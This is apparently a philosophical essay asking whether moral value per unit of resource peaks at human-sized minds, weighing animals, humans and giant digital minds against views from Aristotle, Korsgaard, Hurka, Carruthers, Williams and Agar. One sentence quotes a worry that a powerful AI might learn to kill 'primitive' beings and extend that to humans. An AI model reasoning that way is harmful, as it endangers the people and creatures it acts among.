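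The timing fits this fairly well. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about three million years. At that average rate, a brain grows by about 12 per cent in 300,000 years, roughly the age of our species, and by less than half a per cent in 10,000 years. Humans went from stone tools to philosophy much faster than brains can grow. So if reflection requires a minimum size in brains built like ours, that minimum is probably within a factor of three of our own size, and the estimate of 6 per cent doesn't apply to it.

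But we can't infer what lies above a threshold from being just past it, just as the child at the wall can't infer that taller people don't see any better. We would be the first to ask the question, and would find ourselves just past the threshold, whether moral status levelled off at our level or kept rising for another ten orders of magnitude. Selection therefore doesn't support Huemer's second bend.

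It also gives no reason to expect a peak in awareness. Asking about awareness requires the ability to reason about it, which is different from producing a lot of it per neuron. If bees are aware, awareness began in animals whose brains were far too small for them to reason about it. Awareness per neuron could peak at the size of a bee's brain or a whale's, and humans would still be the only animals asking about it.

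Selection best explains the coincidence if moral status depends on roughly the same ability needed to ask the question. Buchanan's accountability for reasons is a good candidate, because a creature that can debate which minds matter can presumably also give and assess reasons for what it does. Even then, the first reflective brain to evolve need not be the smallest possible one, since people born without a cerebellum can reflect with about a fifth of the usual number of neurons.

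The selection reply may barely change the overall probability of a peak near human size. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone is 90 per cent sure that the threshold for reflection is just below human size. They give a 30 per cent chance that crossing it raises moral value enough to outweigh any advantage of tiny minds, and a 30 per cent chance that value grows more slowly than resource use above that threshold. If these three conditions are independent, the chance of a peak near us is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 8 per cent. The selection reply makes only the first condition very likely, so the other two still need separate arguments.

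### Finding oneself human and not an ant

Some people treat the fact that they are human as evidence about small minds. Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time, or 2.5 million for every human. Suppose I should reason as if I were picked at random from all the ants and humans that are aware. My chance of being human was then about one in 2.5 million if ants are aware, and 100% if they aren't. Finding that I am human therefore seems to be strong evidence that ants aren't aware.

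The result changes if larger experiences are more likely to be picked. Suppose that experience size, Trammell's measure of how much an experience contains, is proportional to the number of neurons, and that an ant has 100,000 neurons. Then 860,000 ants match one human, and the world's ants have only about three times as much experience as its humans. The chance of being human rises to about one in four, which isn't surprising. If experience size grows only as the square root of the number of neurons, the chance is about one in 2,700. By this reasoning, being human is evidence that ants have no experience or very small experiences.

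The argument is weak because people disagree about which creatures to count among those I could have been. An ant can't wonder why it is an ant, so if I count only creatures that can ask that question, I was bound to be human whether or not ants are aware. Some philosophers also hold that a theory is more probable the more observers it implies. On that view, the number of ants raises the probability that ants are aware by exactly as much as my being human lowers it. Even if the argument works for ants, it can't show that value levels off above us, because as far as we know there are no giant minds that anyone could have been.

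### Where the preference for humans comes from

Moral philosophers usually treat widely shared intuitions as evidence. Kahane and Caviola, in *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?*, quote Jeff McMahan's view that common intuitions deserve some trust unless they obviously come from collective self-interest, factual error or some other discrediting source. The reasons people rank humans first therefore matter.

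Self-interest could plausibly bias people toward discounting small brains. On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik notes that life is a lot harder for anyone who has to worry about them. He also quotes a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who worry that a powerful AI might learn from us that it is moral to kill annoying insects because their brains are primitive, and then apply the same reasoning to humans. But he also mentions a bias in the other direction, since people who imagine consciousness as something a creature either has or lacks may assume too readily that every conscious creature has it equally. And because he thinks there is no objectively correct way to weigh minds, he allows that the widespread indifference to insects may simply reflect what people care about.

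Surveys offer some evidence about whether these intuitions follow anything in the brain. In 2019 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, asked his readers on Tumblr how many of each of six animals equal one adult human in moral value. Fifty people answered, 21 of them vegetarians. Their median answers were close to the number of each animal needed to match one human's cortical neurons. For example, 53 cows have as many cortical neurons as one human, and the median answer was 50 cows.

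A commenter then asked 263 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, a similar question, and the median answer was three cows. Alexander withdrew his conclusion in Slate Star Codex's *Partial Retraction Of Post On Animal Value And Neural Number*. Rethink Priorities' *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count* describes a third survey, with 526 responses, which mostly explained the difference between the first two. Many people say that no number of chickens is equal to a human. The medians are similar to Alexander's if these answers are counted as infinite, and similar to the commenter's if they are left out. The table shows how many of each animal equal one human by each method. The neuron figure for lobsters, which have no cortex, is a stand-in.

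| Animal | Ratio of cortical neurons | Slate Star Codex (50 people) | Commenter (263 people) | Rethink Priorities, refusals counted | Rethink Priorities, refusals left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster | 160,000 | 4,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 75 |
| Chicken | 320 | 500 | 25 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Cow | 53 | 50 | 3 | 50 | 6 |
| Pig | 38 | 35 | 5 | 50 | 10 |
| Elephant | 2.9 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Chimpanzee | 2.6 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

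In Slate Star Codex's *Update To Partial Retraction Of Animal Value And Neuron Number*, Alexander said it wasn't clear how much anyone should conclude from all this, though he still thought it was neat. People disagreed far more than the medians suggest. For each animal in the third survey, between 14 and 33 per cent of people said one animal equals one human, and between 18 and 32 per cent said no number does. Rethink Priorities also found that the correlation with neurons stayed just as high when it replaced the median values with a ranking from one to six. So the surveys show that people rank these animals in roughly the order of their neuron counts, but not that the values people give them match those counts.

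Even a perfect match between moral value and cortical neuron count wouldn't favour human-sized minds. If 53 cows matter as much as one human and together have as many cortical neurons, cows and humans have the same value per neuron. In Alexander's data, value may rise more steeply with neuron count just below the human level. From pigs to chimpanzees, neurons increase fifteenfold and value sevenfold, whereas from chimpanzees to humans, neurons increase 2.6-fold and value fivefold. But in the third survey, two elephants equal one human, which is fewer elephants than their neuron count would suggest, so the steeper rise may not be meaningful. None of the surveys asked about a mind larger than ours.

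Unlike surveys about real animals, experiments can vary mental ability separately from species. In one of the six studies in *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022), 253 Americans chose whether to give a life-saving medicine to a human or a chimpanzee whose mental capacities were at an animal, human or above-human level. When the two had equal capacities, 70.0 per cent put the human first and 3.1 per cent the chimpanzee. When the chimpanzee's capacities were higher, 53.3 per cent still put the human first and 28.9 per cent chose the chimpanzee.

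Mental capacity did make some difference. Between two chimpanzees, 61.7 per cent favoured the more capable one, but between two humans only 51.4 per cent did, and most of the rest thought it equally right to save either. Capacity therefore affected people's judgements less among humans than among chimpanzees, which is a mild version of the flattening in Huemer's graph. But the levels of ability were the same for both species, so the flattening depends on whether the individuals were described as human rather than on how capable they were.

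Another study, with 559 participants, replaced the chimpanzees with imaginary extraterrestrials. Some participants read that these beings typically had advanced minds like ours, and others read that they typically had basic ones. In the first group, 55.1 per cent of people put humans first, compared with 60.2 per cent in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the later studies, many participants thought that every species should give priority to its own members. On that view, a chimpanzee with medicine to give should save a chimpanzee over a human, so someone who holds it can favour humans without thinking that human minds are better.

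Kahane and Caviola found an even starker contrast when they asked 203 people whether it would be permissible to kill ten individuals to develop a vaccine that would save a hundred others of the same kind. Participants thought this was more wrong when the individuals were human patients who had permanently lost all capacity for pleasure and pain than when they were puppies with an extremely high capacity for both. This is hard to explain by anything the patients could still feel or do, though respect for who they used to be may play a part. Kahane and Caviola add that the full tendency to put humans first probably emerges only in early adulthood.

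Body size by itself seems to matter little. *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*, by Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, reports three experiments in which 652 English-speaking adults chose which of two groups of imaginary aliens they would save from a fire. Each pair of species differed in only one respect. One group always had ten members, and the other grew or shrank by one after each participant's choice, until people were about equally willing to save either. In the first experiment, with 50 participants, whether the aliens weighed 45 kilograms or one gram made no reliable difference.

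The aliens' perceptual abilities mattered more. In the second experiment, 212 participants valued ten aliens that could tell very similar colours apart about as much as 16 that couldn't. They valued ten that recognised themselves in a mirror as much as between 12 and 13 that didn't. Hiding after stealing food, another sign of self-awareness, made no clear difference. A third experiment, with 390 participants, gave similar results. Mirror recognition raised participants' ratings of how conscious the aliens were at least as much as good colour vision did, but it had less effect on which aliens participants saved.

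This fits poorly with the claim that common intuition supports a threshold at human-like reflection, since bees can also learn to distinguish similar colours. The evidence is limited because participants rated even the less capable aliens as highly conscious, so they were not comparing aware creatures with unaware ones. Participants also placed more value on aliens whose DNA used the same four chemical bases as ours. Those who saved the aliens with human-like biology tended to rate them as more conscious, so they may have taken familiar biology as a sign of awareness. But a separate experiment testing this explanation found no evidence for it.

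The experiments suggest that people respond partly to what a creature can feel and do, and partly to whether it is human. The second response would lead people to rank humans highest wherever the true peak was, so the common conviction that humans come first is poor evidence for a peak at human size. It isn't evidence against one either, because a biased belief can still be true.

### What impartiality rules out

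Human-sized minds can still rank highest on an impartial view, as long as the reason isn't that they are human. A doctor who treats her own daughter before other accident victims is likewise impartial if her daughter has the worst injuries and she would have done the same for a stranger's child with those injuries.

One way to test a proposed reason is to state it without mentioning humans and ask whether beings with very different brains would have to accept it. Suppose scientists discovered that awareness grows faster than the number of neurons up to about 100 billion neurons and more slowly after that, so that brains of about our size produce the most awareness per neuron. An alien with a brain a thousand times the size of ours would have to accept this. Nobody has evidence for such a law, but it wouldn't be biased toward humans.

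A proposal can fail the test without using the word "human". Someone could propose, for example, that minds with 60 to 100 billion neurons matter most. If the only reason for choosing that range is that human brains fall within it, the proposal favours humans as much as if it named them. A list of morally important abilities has the same fault if they were all taken from humans.

Accountability for reasons does better, because an alien or a machine could have it and Buchanan can explain why it matters without referring to our species. He would still need to show that nothing above it matters more. Caplan's graph is harder to defend. Its horizontal axis, intelligence, is impartial enough because aliens can be intelligent too. But his only support for where he puts the two bends is that the placement seems right to him and to nearly everyone else who can understand the idea, and all of these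 people are human.

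## Would basing well-being on human nature make the peak more plausible?

Shulman and Bostrom allow that a best size near our own might arise "more naturally" if we base the concept of well-being on human experience or human nature, but they don't say how. A philosopher could do this in at least three ways, which lead to different results. She could hold that a creature does well when it flourishes as a member of its kind, take the meaning of "welfare" or "consciousness" from the human case, or hold that humans have special reasons to favour humans.

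To compare them, imagine three minds that each live as well as they can. The first has as many neurons as a mouse, about 1/1,200 of the human number. The second has as many as a human, and the third has a thousand times as many as a human. If the resources a mind needs are proportional to its neurons, one human uses as much as 1,200 mice, and the largest mind uses as much as a thousand humans.

### Flourishing as a member of one's kind

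Aristotle thought that what is good for a thing depends on its function. Korsgaard gives the example of a knife in *Animal Selves and the Good*. A good knife is sharp because its function is to cut, and a whetstone is good for the knife because it sharpens it. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle looked for the function of a human being. Plants also grow and animals also perceive, so he took reason to be the ability unique to us. He concluded that the human good is a life of reasoning well and acting well on reason.

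Aristotle's own theory has a threshold just below humans, since he denied that other animals can be happy in the full sense. But it has no plateau at the human level. He thought the gods are happier than we are because they contemplate perfectly, so a giant mind that reasoned much better than humans could presumably be happier too.

Modern philosophers who follow him mostly drop this ranking. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot judges each living thing by how its own species lives. By this standard, a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't join the hunt is defective, whereas a leopard that hunts alone is not. Michael Thompson analyses sentences that describe how a species lives, such as "the mayfly breeds shortly before dying". This sentence can be true even if most mayflies die before breeding, because it describes the mayfly's life cycle and not what happens to the average mayfly.

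By this kind of standard, the mouse, the human and the giant all flourish completely. Foot and Thompson offer no common scale on which a perfect wolf does better than a perfect mayfly, and if we don't compare kinds at all, no size is best. If we nevertheless gave each flourishing mind one point, 1,200 mice would earn 1,200 points using the same resources as one human, who would earn one. A thousand humans would earn 1,000 points to the giant's one. Treating kinds equally therefore favours the smallest minds.

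The case for tiny minds becomes stronger if someone can design the kind of mind as well as the individual. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind could have a purpose in whatever sense humans have one, perhaps from its creator's intentions. A creator could then make a kind of mind whose only purpose is to get a red button pressed once. Such a mind would flourish perfectly with almost no resources. Foot and Thompson could answer that their theories concern living things, but a breeder who produced very simple animals with very simple needs would raise the same problem.

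Shulman and Bostrom admit that it is "less clear" how to understand radically superhuman flourishing on an Aristotelian account. This may be why a human-scale peak seems natural. If doing well means being an excellent human, a giant mind can't do better than an excellent human. But by the standard for mice, it also can't do better than an excellent mouse, so the same limit applies at every size.

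Martha Nussbaum's theory is more explicitly about justice. In *Justice for Animals* (2023), she argues that every sentient animal should have the chance to live the life characteristic of its species, including health, play and relationships. She rejects the old view of nature as a ladder with humans at the top. In her earlier *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she accepted that complex creatures can suffer more kinds of harm than simple ones. For example, a child who is never taught to read loses a great deal, while a mouse loses nothing. By the same reasoning, a giant mind could probably suffer kinds of harm that humans can't.

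### Good for whom?

Korsgaard rejects ranking creatures at all. She calls value "tethered", meaning that anything good must be good for some creature, and anything important must be important to some creature. She then asks to whom humans are supposed to be more important than other animals. We may be more important to ourselves, but that gives a mouse no reason to see us as more important. For humans to matter more in an absolute sense, our good would have to matter more even from the mouse's point of view. She thinks this could be true only if the whole world existed for the sake of human good, an idea she regards as a relic of religion.

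Korsgaard gives a similar answer to people who think human lives are better because they contain art, music and science. *Précis of Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard, 2022) argues that these things aren't good for animals that can't appreciate them, so an animal's life is no worse without them. In a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books, she says of a rabbit's life that "for her it contains absolutely everything of value", except possibly the lives of the rabbit's offspring. Likewise, if a giant mind enjoyed an art form that no human could understand, our lives would be no worse without it.

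Tethered value also can't be added up across creatures. In *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard*, Korsgaard accepts that on her view, what is good for one creature plus what is good for another need not be good for anyone. She grants that helping both Jack and Jill seems better than helping Jack alone, which suggests that their benefits add up, but a problem arises when increasing the total means taking something from one of them. Without such totals, we can't compare the combined value of 1,200 mice with that of one human, so no size of mind, human or otherwise, is best.

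Korsgaard makes one concession that could make brain size relevant again. In her view, an animal has a self to the extent that its point of view is unified, both at one moment and over time. Learning, friendships and long-term projects all help to unify it. An animal whose experiences are mostly disconnected may have less of a self to lose, so its death may matter less to it. Korsgaard says she is ambivalent about this conclusion, and she is even less sure that it applies to pain. She also notes that an animal may suffer more than a human because it doesn't know that its pain will soon end.

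If the concession is right, a human may have more at stake than a mouse. But the concession gives no reason to think that selves stop becoming more unified at the human level. People forget most of their lives, abandon projects and act against their own values, and a larger mind might do these things much less. A giant mind might instead be less unified than a human one if its parts communicated slowly. On this view, what matters is how unified a mind is, which depends on its design as well as its size.

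Korsgaard doubts that we can benefit animals by extensively changing their natures, because this amounts to replacing them with other animals. Enlarging a mouse's mind a thousandfold would therefore not make that mouse better off, and the same may be true of enlarging a human's. This is a reason to leave existing creatures roughly as they are, whatever the size of their minds.

### Perfecting human nature

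Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) uses human nature differently. Hurka holds that a good human life develops the properties essential to humans as living things. He identifies these as a body that works well, theoretical reason for understanding the world, and practical reason for forming and carrying out plans. He presents this as a theory of what makes a life good, not of what is good for the person living it, so applying it to well-being takes an extra step.

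Hurka doesn't set a level at which reason is developed enough. On his account, knowledge is worth more when it is more general and explains more, so a physicist's grasp of a basic law is worth more than a memorised list of phone numbers. An achievement is worth more when it organises more of a person's other aims. A mind a thousand times the size of ours could presumably know deeper laws and carry out plans with many more layers. If it shares our rational nature, it would score higher on his account than any human.

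The giant has no human body, so it may miss out on physical perfection altogether. But if a perfectionist therefore denies that it shares our nature, then it has a different nature of its own to perfect, and each kind again has a separate standard. If the perfectionist instead judges every creature by human nature, the mouse does badly because it is a poor human. Someone could equally judge humans by the nature of bats and mark us down for being unable to find insects by echo. Perfectionism gives a peak at human size only if human nature is the standard for everyone and having more reason than humans do adds nothing. Hurka provides no support for the second condition.

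### A concept that starts with us

Another way to anchor well-being in human experience is to say that we learn what consciousness or welfare is from our own case, and that the concept applies less to minds that are less like ours. In his workshop slides *The problem of animal consciousness* (2017), Peter Carruthers says that theorising about consciousness has to begin from the human case. The position he built on this comes closest to a worked-out version of the idea, although he doesn't think that value fades as minds become less human.

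Carruthers accepts global workspace theory and thinks that in humans the workspace either broadcasts a perception or doesn't. The broadcast reaches systems that we use to report what we perceive, reflect on it and think about our own minds. Other animals have simpler forms of some of these systems and lack others, and different species may resemble us in different respects.

He denies that consciousness comes in degrees, so in his view partial resemblance to us can't make an animal partly conscious. He argues on The Brains Blog that the way we apply the concept of consciousness to ourselves doesn't settle how much resemblance is enough. We could only stipulate a boundary, so he thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether animals are conscious.

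*The Positive Semantic Argument*, his next post, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Carruthers imagines someone moving to a new city who sees a neighbourhood and exclaims that this is the sort of place to live. The person may be unable to say what sort of place it is. Another neighbourhood is of the same sort if someone with the same dispositions would judge it to be. Similarly, to ask whether a monkey has experiences like *this* is to ask what I would judge if my own way of thinking about experience operated in the monkey's mind. But a monkey that could think about its experiences in that way would no longer have a monkey's mind. Carruthers accepts that this also applies to human infants and some adults with brain damage.

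Neither argument makes animals matter less. Carruthers thinks that once we know how a monkey's mind works, there is no further fact about whether it is conscious. Simon reports in *Human and Animal Minds*, a review of Carruthers's book of the same name, that Carruthers doesn't think consciousness is what matters morally. His view would produce a peak only if someone added that a mind's welfare counts in proportion to how closely that mind resembles a human's.

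Other philosophers dispute the arguments themselves. *Global workspace theory and animal consciousness* accuses Carruthers of a double standard in how he treats our ordinary concept of consciousness. He holds that science could never overturn the idea that consciousness doesn't come in degrees, yet he readily gives up the idea that there is always a fact about whether a creature is conscious. The same paper suggests that consciousness may depend on a core broadcasting mechanism, and that it may be a definite fact that some animals have it. Black, in *The global workspace theory, the phenomenal concept strategy*, objects that Carruthers's argument would also rule out facts about consciousness in humans.

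### A peak in likeness

Suppose, despite these objections, that we weight minds by their likeness to ours. The human then gets a weight of 1, and the mouse and the giant might each get 0.2. This creates a peak in value per mind, but not yet in value per unit of resource. If all three otherwise have the same welfare, 1,200 mice with a weight of 0.2 are worth 240 humans. Humans have more value per unit of resource than mice only if a mouse's weight is below 1/1,200. A mouse that resembled us in just one respect out of a hundred would presumably have a higher weight than that.

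The giant's weight depends on what likeness means. If it means having the abilities humans have, a giant with all of them and many more is fully like us, and its weight is 1. Carruthers's test also seems easier to apply to such a giant than to a monkey, since the giant could reflect on its own experiences. If likeness also requires having no abilities that humans lack, each extra ability lowers the giant's weight. Only this second meaning makes value decline beyond the human level, and it is hard to see why a new sense or a better memory should make a being's pain count for less.

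Likeness to a human mind also doesn't follow size closely. A person born without a cerebellum has about a fifth of the usual number of neurons but much the same kind of mind. A computer copy of a human mind that ran a thousand times faster would use roughly a thousand times the hardware and still think as we do. If likeness is what matters, the best use of resources is the smallest mind that is sufficiently like a human's, which may be much smaller than ours.

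If elephants could philosophise, they might likewise take the meaning of "consciousness" from elephant experience and find that value fades as minds become less like an elephant's. Their peak would be at a brain with three times as many neurons as ours, and a giant's would be at a thousand times our size. An impartial judge would have no reason to prefer one of these peaks to another. We may have to begin with human experience because it is the only kind we know directly, but that doesn't make it the maximum.

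### Loyalty to one's own species

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended the preference for humans without claiming that human minds are better. In *The Human Prejudice*, he argues that nothing is important from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view, but that humans are more important to us. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send as much help as we can for that reason alone.

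Williams was replying to Singer, who thinks killing a person is especially serious because of the person's abilities, such as self-awareness, and not their species. Williams asks why these abilities should count if being human doesn't. If they count because we care about them, we also care about being human. If they count because it is simply better for the world to contain them, someone has to explain who or what it is better for. He observes that the variety of insects is as spectacular as anything in evolution, so even if it could be simply better for one sort of animal to flourish, it isn't clear why it should be ours.

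Williams's view gives no support to a peak at human size. To ask which size of mind yields the most value per unit of resource, we need a standpoint from which to compare the value of a mouse, a human and a giant. Williams denies that there is one, so he rejects the question that a believer in a peak is trying to answer.

Many utilitarians think they can supply the missing standpoint by imagining an ideal observer who knows about all suffering and cares about all of it equally. Williams argues that feeling every creature's pain as vividly as one's own, even for a few seconds, would be unendurable, and that anyone guided by it would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and the philosopher Julian Savulescu answered that the observer would also feel everyone's happiness. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by doubting that this happiness would much console a being in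 such torment.

Grau may be right about how a human would react, but one can compare amounts of suffering without feeling it. A doctor can work out which of two treatments prevents more pain across a thousand patients, and she would do it worse if she felt all that pain herself.

Williams ends with a story about aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They plan to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Some humans want to cooperate, and others resist under the slogan "Defend humanity". Williams thinks the resisters appeal to an ethical idea we already have, loyalty to one's species. He compares them with a people defending its culture against assimilation. The resisters don't have to believe human brains are the best size, and the aliens can be equally loyal to their own kind.

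### How far loyalty goes

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, change Williams's example to test what the loyalty is based on. If the people in the burning building are permanently unconscious, the case for sending every available rescuer is much weaker. If a rescuer can save either a permanently unconscious human or a kindly alien with all the abilities of a person, they think the rescuer must save the alien. These cases suggest that the people in the original example mattered mostly because they were persons.

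Pugh and colleagues think loyalty may permit a rescuer to save a human person over an alien person, perhaps because humans share a history in which they developed the abilities that make them persons. But they consider this a weak reason that applies only after we have met our duties to all persons. They also report that the philosophers John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, whose accounts of partiality they draw on, doubt that loyalty to humanity makes sense on those accounts.

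Even this modest loyalty doesn't depend on brain size. An alien with 86 billion neurons would get no preference, because it has no share in human history. A person whose mind grew a thousandfold through a long series of small improvements might still count as one of us. Savulescu imagined discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. He thought we wouldn't care, and that this shows species is morally irrelevant. Grau replies that the silicon people would count as human in the everyday sense, which is the sense that matters. If so, "human" covers whoever lives among us in the right way, regardless of how much hardware their minds need.

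Shulman and Bostrom urge anyone defending a special privilege for humans to look first at the history of similar positions. People once widely accepted now-discredited doctrines that justified oppressing other human groups and abusing animals. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would be akin to racial supremacy. They also point out that if we may favour those we share our lives with, this could include a digital assistant or colleague more readily than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

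One reply is that loyalty doesn't require a belief in higher status. Parents who pay for their own child's education needn't think that other children matter less. Grau says that valuing humanity as such is compatible with some non-human having a status equal to ours or higher. Loyalty therefore differs from the doctrine of a master race, though people can also seriously harm outsiders without thinking them inferior. Anyone who replies this way also gives up the claim that human-sized minds produce the most value, since a loyal person can favour humans while believing that giants are a better use of resources.

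In the example of the mouse, the human and the giant, a loyal human multiplies the human's interests by some factor, and a loyal giant does the same for the giant's. If mice produce 100 times as much welfare per unit of resource as humans, the human's factor must exceed 100 for humans to come first. The reasons Pugh and colleagues describe are far too weak for that, because they do little more than break ties.

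The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a related idea, a bias towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even when something better could replace them. Pugh and colleagues imagine that we could build a more beautiful pyramid than the Great Pyramid of Giza, but only by demolishing the original and using its site. Cohen's view gives us a reason to refuse, although he accepts that a large enough improvement could outweigh it. His view similarly gives us a reason not to replace existing humans with better minds, but no reason to prefer human-sized minds when we create new ones without replacing anyone.

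Loyalty may also require very little sacrifice. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving 99.99 per cent of all resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. They think this could be at least 90 per cent as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, David Mathers complains that they don't explain how they reach the 90 per cent figure, though he presumes their reason is that extra wealth helps people less once they are very well off.

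### Values that hold for humans

Agar's case against creating greater minds also appeals to what is good from a human point of view. His book *Humanity's End* (2010) defends what he calls species-relativism, the view that members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), a blog post about the book, reconstructs his reasoning as follows:

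1. Humans should promote or honour their own values.
2. What members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings that are no longer human.
4. So it may create beings whose lives lack value for humans.
5. So we should not pursue it.

The step from "may" to "should not" relies on a precautionary principle that even a small chance of a very bad outcome can justify avoiding an action. *The Species-Relativist Argument* notes that Agar still has to specify how bad the outcome must be and how strong the evidence for it must be. It also asks why we shouldn't simply switch to a perspective from which the new lives are valuable. Agar answers that boundaries between species are more likely to matter morally than boundaries between cultures.

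Agar's later book, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), comes closer to describing a peak. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Agar accepts some moderate enhancements, which raise an ability to a level within or close to what is currently possible for humans, but rejects radical ones, which go far beyond it. He argues that, by human standards, a larger improvement can be worth less than a smaller one. For example, a runner might be proud to finish a marathon ten minutes faster, but might no longer see the point of running one if new legs could carry him round the course in ten minutes.

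In Agar's argument, value does rise with ability and then fall, and the turning point is near the human level. But this is the value of changes to people who already have human aims. A being that had never cared about marathons would lose nothing by being too fast for them. An ant that valued carrying single grains of sand could similarly object to being made human. Agar's argument supports leaving the human roughly human, but it doesn't show that a giant that has always been a giant has a worse life than ours.

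*Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?* (2013) objects that Agar's separate argument against creating beings of higher moral status is biased in favour of mere persons. The objection is strong if Agar means that creating such beings would be bad from every point of view. Shulman and Bostrom read him more cautiously, as offering at least a human-relative reason against it. Humans may well have such a reason, just as a small shop owner has a reason to oppose a supermarket next door, whether or not the supermarket would benefit the town.

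### Can a mind have too much of one good?

On some objective list theories, the best lives combine several goods, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship, in reasonable proportion. This need for balance is a different reason to doubt that giant minds would do better than humans, and it doesn't depend on loyalty to anyone. But Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to exceed us in many of these goods. They describe "super-achievers" that pursue ever more elaborate projects without losing motivation, and minds that sustain more and deeper friendships than we can.

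One of Mathers's objections is that a mind designed to get the most out of one good might get very little of the others. Shulman and Bostrom suggest reducing the boredom and tolerance that limit human pleasures. But Mathers points out that people who never tire of one good have little reason to move on to another. A mind that never grew bored might repeat the same pleasure for ever. A hedonist could still call that an excellent life, but someone who values balance might rank it below an ordinary human's.

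A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose a life's value is the cube root of its knowledge, achievement and friendship multiplied together. A life with 10 units of each has a value of 10. A life with 28 units of knowledge and 1 each of achievement and friendship has the same total, 30 units, but a value of only about 3. The model also assumes that the amount of goods a mind can have is proportional to its size.

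| Mind | Knowledge | Achievement | Friendship | Value | Value per human's worth of resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Lopsided giant | 29,980 | 10 | 10 | 144 | 0.14 |
| Balanced giant | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Giant, if each good stops counting at 10 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 |

The lopsided giant uses resources terribly inefficiently. It has as much achievement and friendship as a human and almost three thousand times the knowledge, yet its life is only about 14 times as valuable. The balanced giant is exactly as efficient as a human. A need for balance therefore doesn't limit how good a life can be, as long as all the goods grow together. Balance doesn't require boredom either. People who eat a varied diet may be following a plan rather than getting bored, and a designer could give a mind a preference for variety without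 making any pleasure fade.

A plateau requires satiety, which means that beyond some amount, more of a good adds nothing. This is plausible for some goods, such as friendship, since a person with twenty close friends may gain nothing from another. It is much less plausible for knowledge, since even the best-informed people know a tiny part of what there is to know. Even where humans reach satiety, the cause may be a limit that a larger mind wouldn't share. Someone with twenty close friends may have no time for another, but a mind that could hold a thousand conversations at once would have time.

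Balance does more to rule out small minds. Because the model multiplies the goods together, a life that lacks any one of them has no value. If mice can't achieve anything in the relevant sense, no number of mice is worth one human. Human-sized minds would then be the best use of resources if every good on the list required a mind of nearly human size and stopped adding value soon above that size. The list would also have to be right for all minds, not just for the humans who wrote it. A giant's list might include a good that no human can have, and the same model would then give every human life a value of zero.

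Mathers also doubts that digital minds could feel more intense pleasure than humans can. Nobody knows how to compare the intensity of feelings in different minds, and he thinks that one of the best solutions implies that every mind capable of pleasure has the same maximum. In reply, a commenter imagined one person whose worst suffering is 20 times as intense as their greatest pleasure, and another for whom it is 40 times as intense. If their greatest pleasures are equally intense, their worst suffering can't be. Mathers conceded that this probably rules out the simple version of his solution.

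Even if he were right about intensity, a larger mind could contain more experience at the maximum, as Shulman and Bostrom suggest. If the amount doesn't grow with size either, the plateau begins at the smallest mind that can feel pleasure. A mouse at its happiest would then be as well off as a human at their happiest, while using a 1,200th of the resources.
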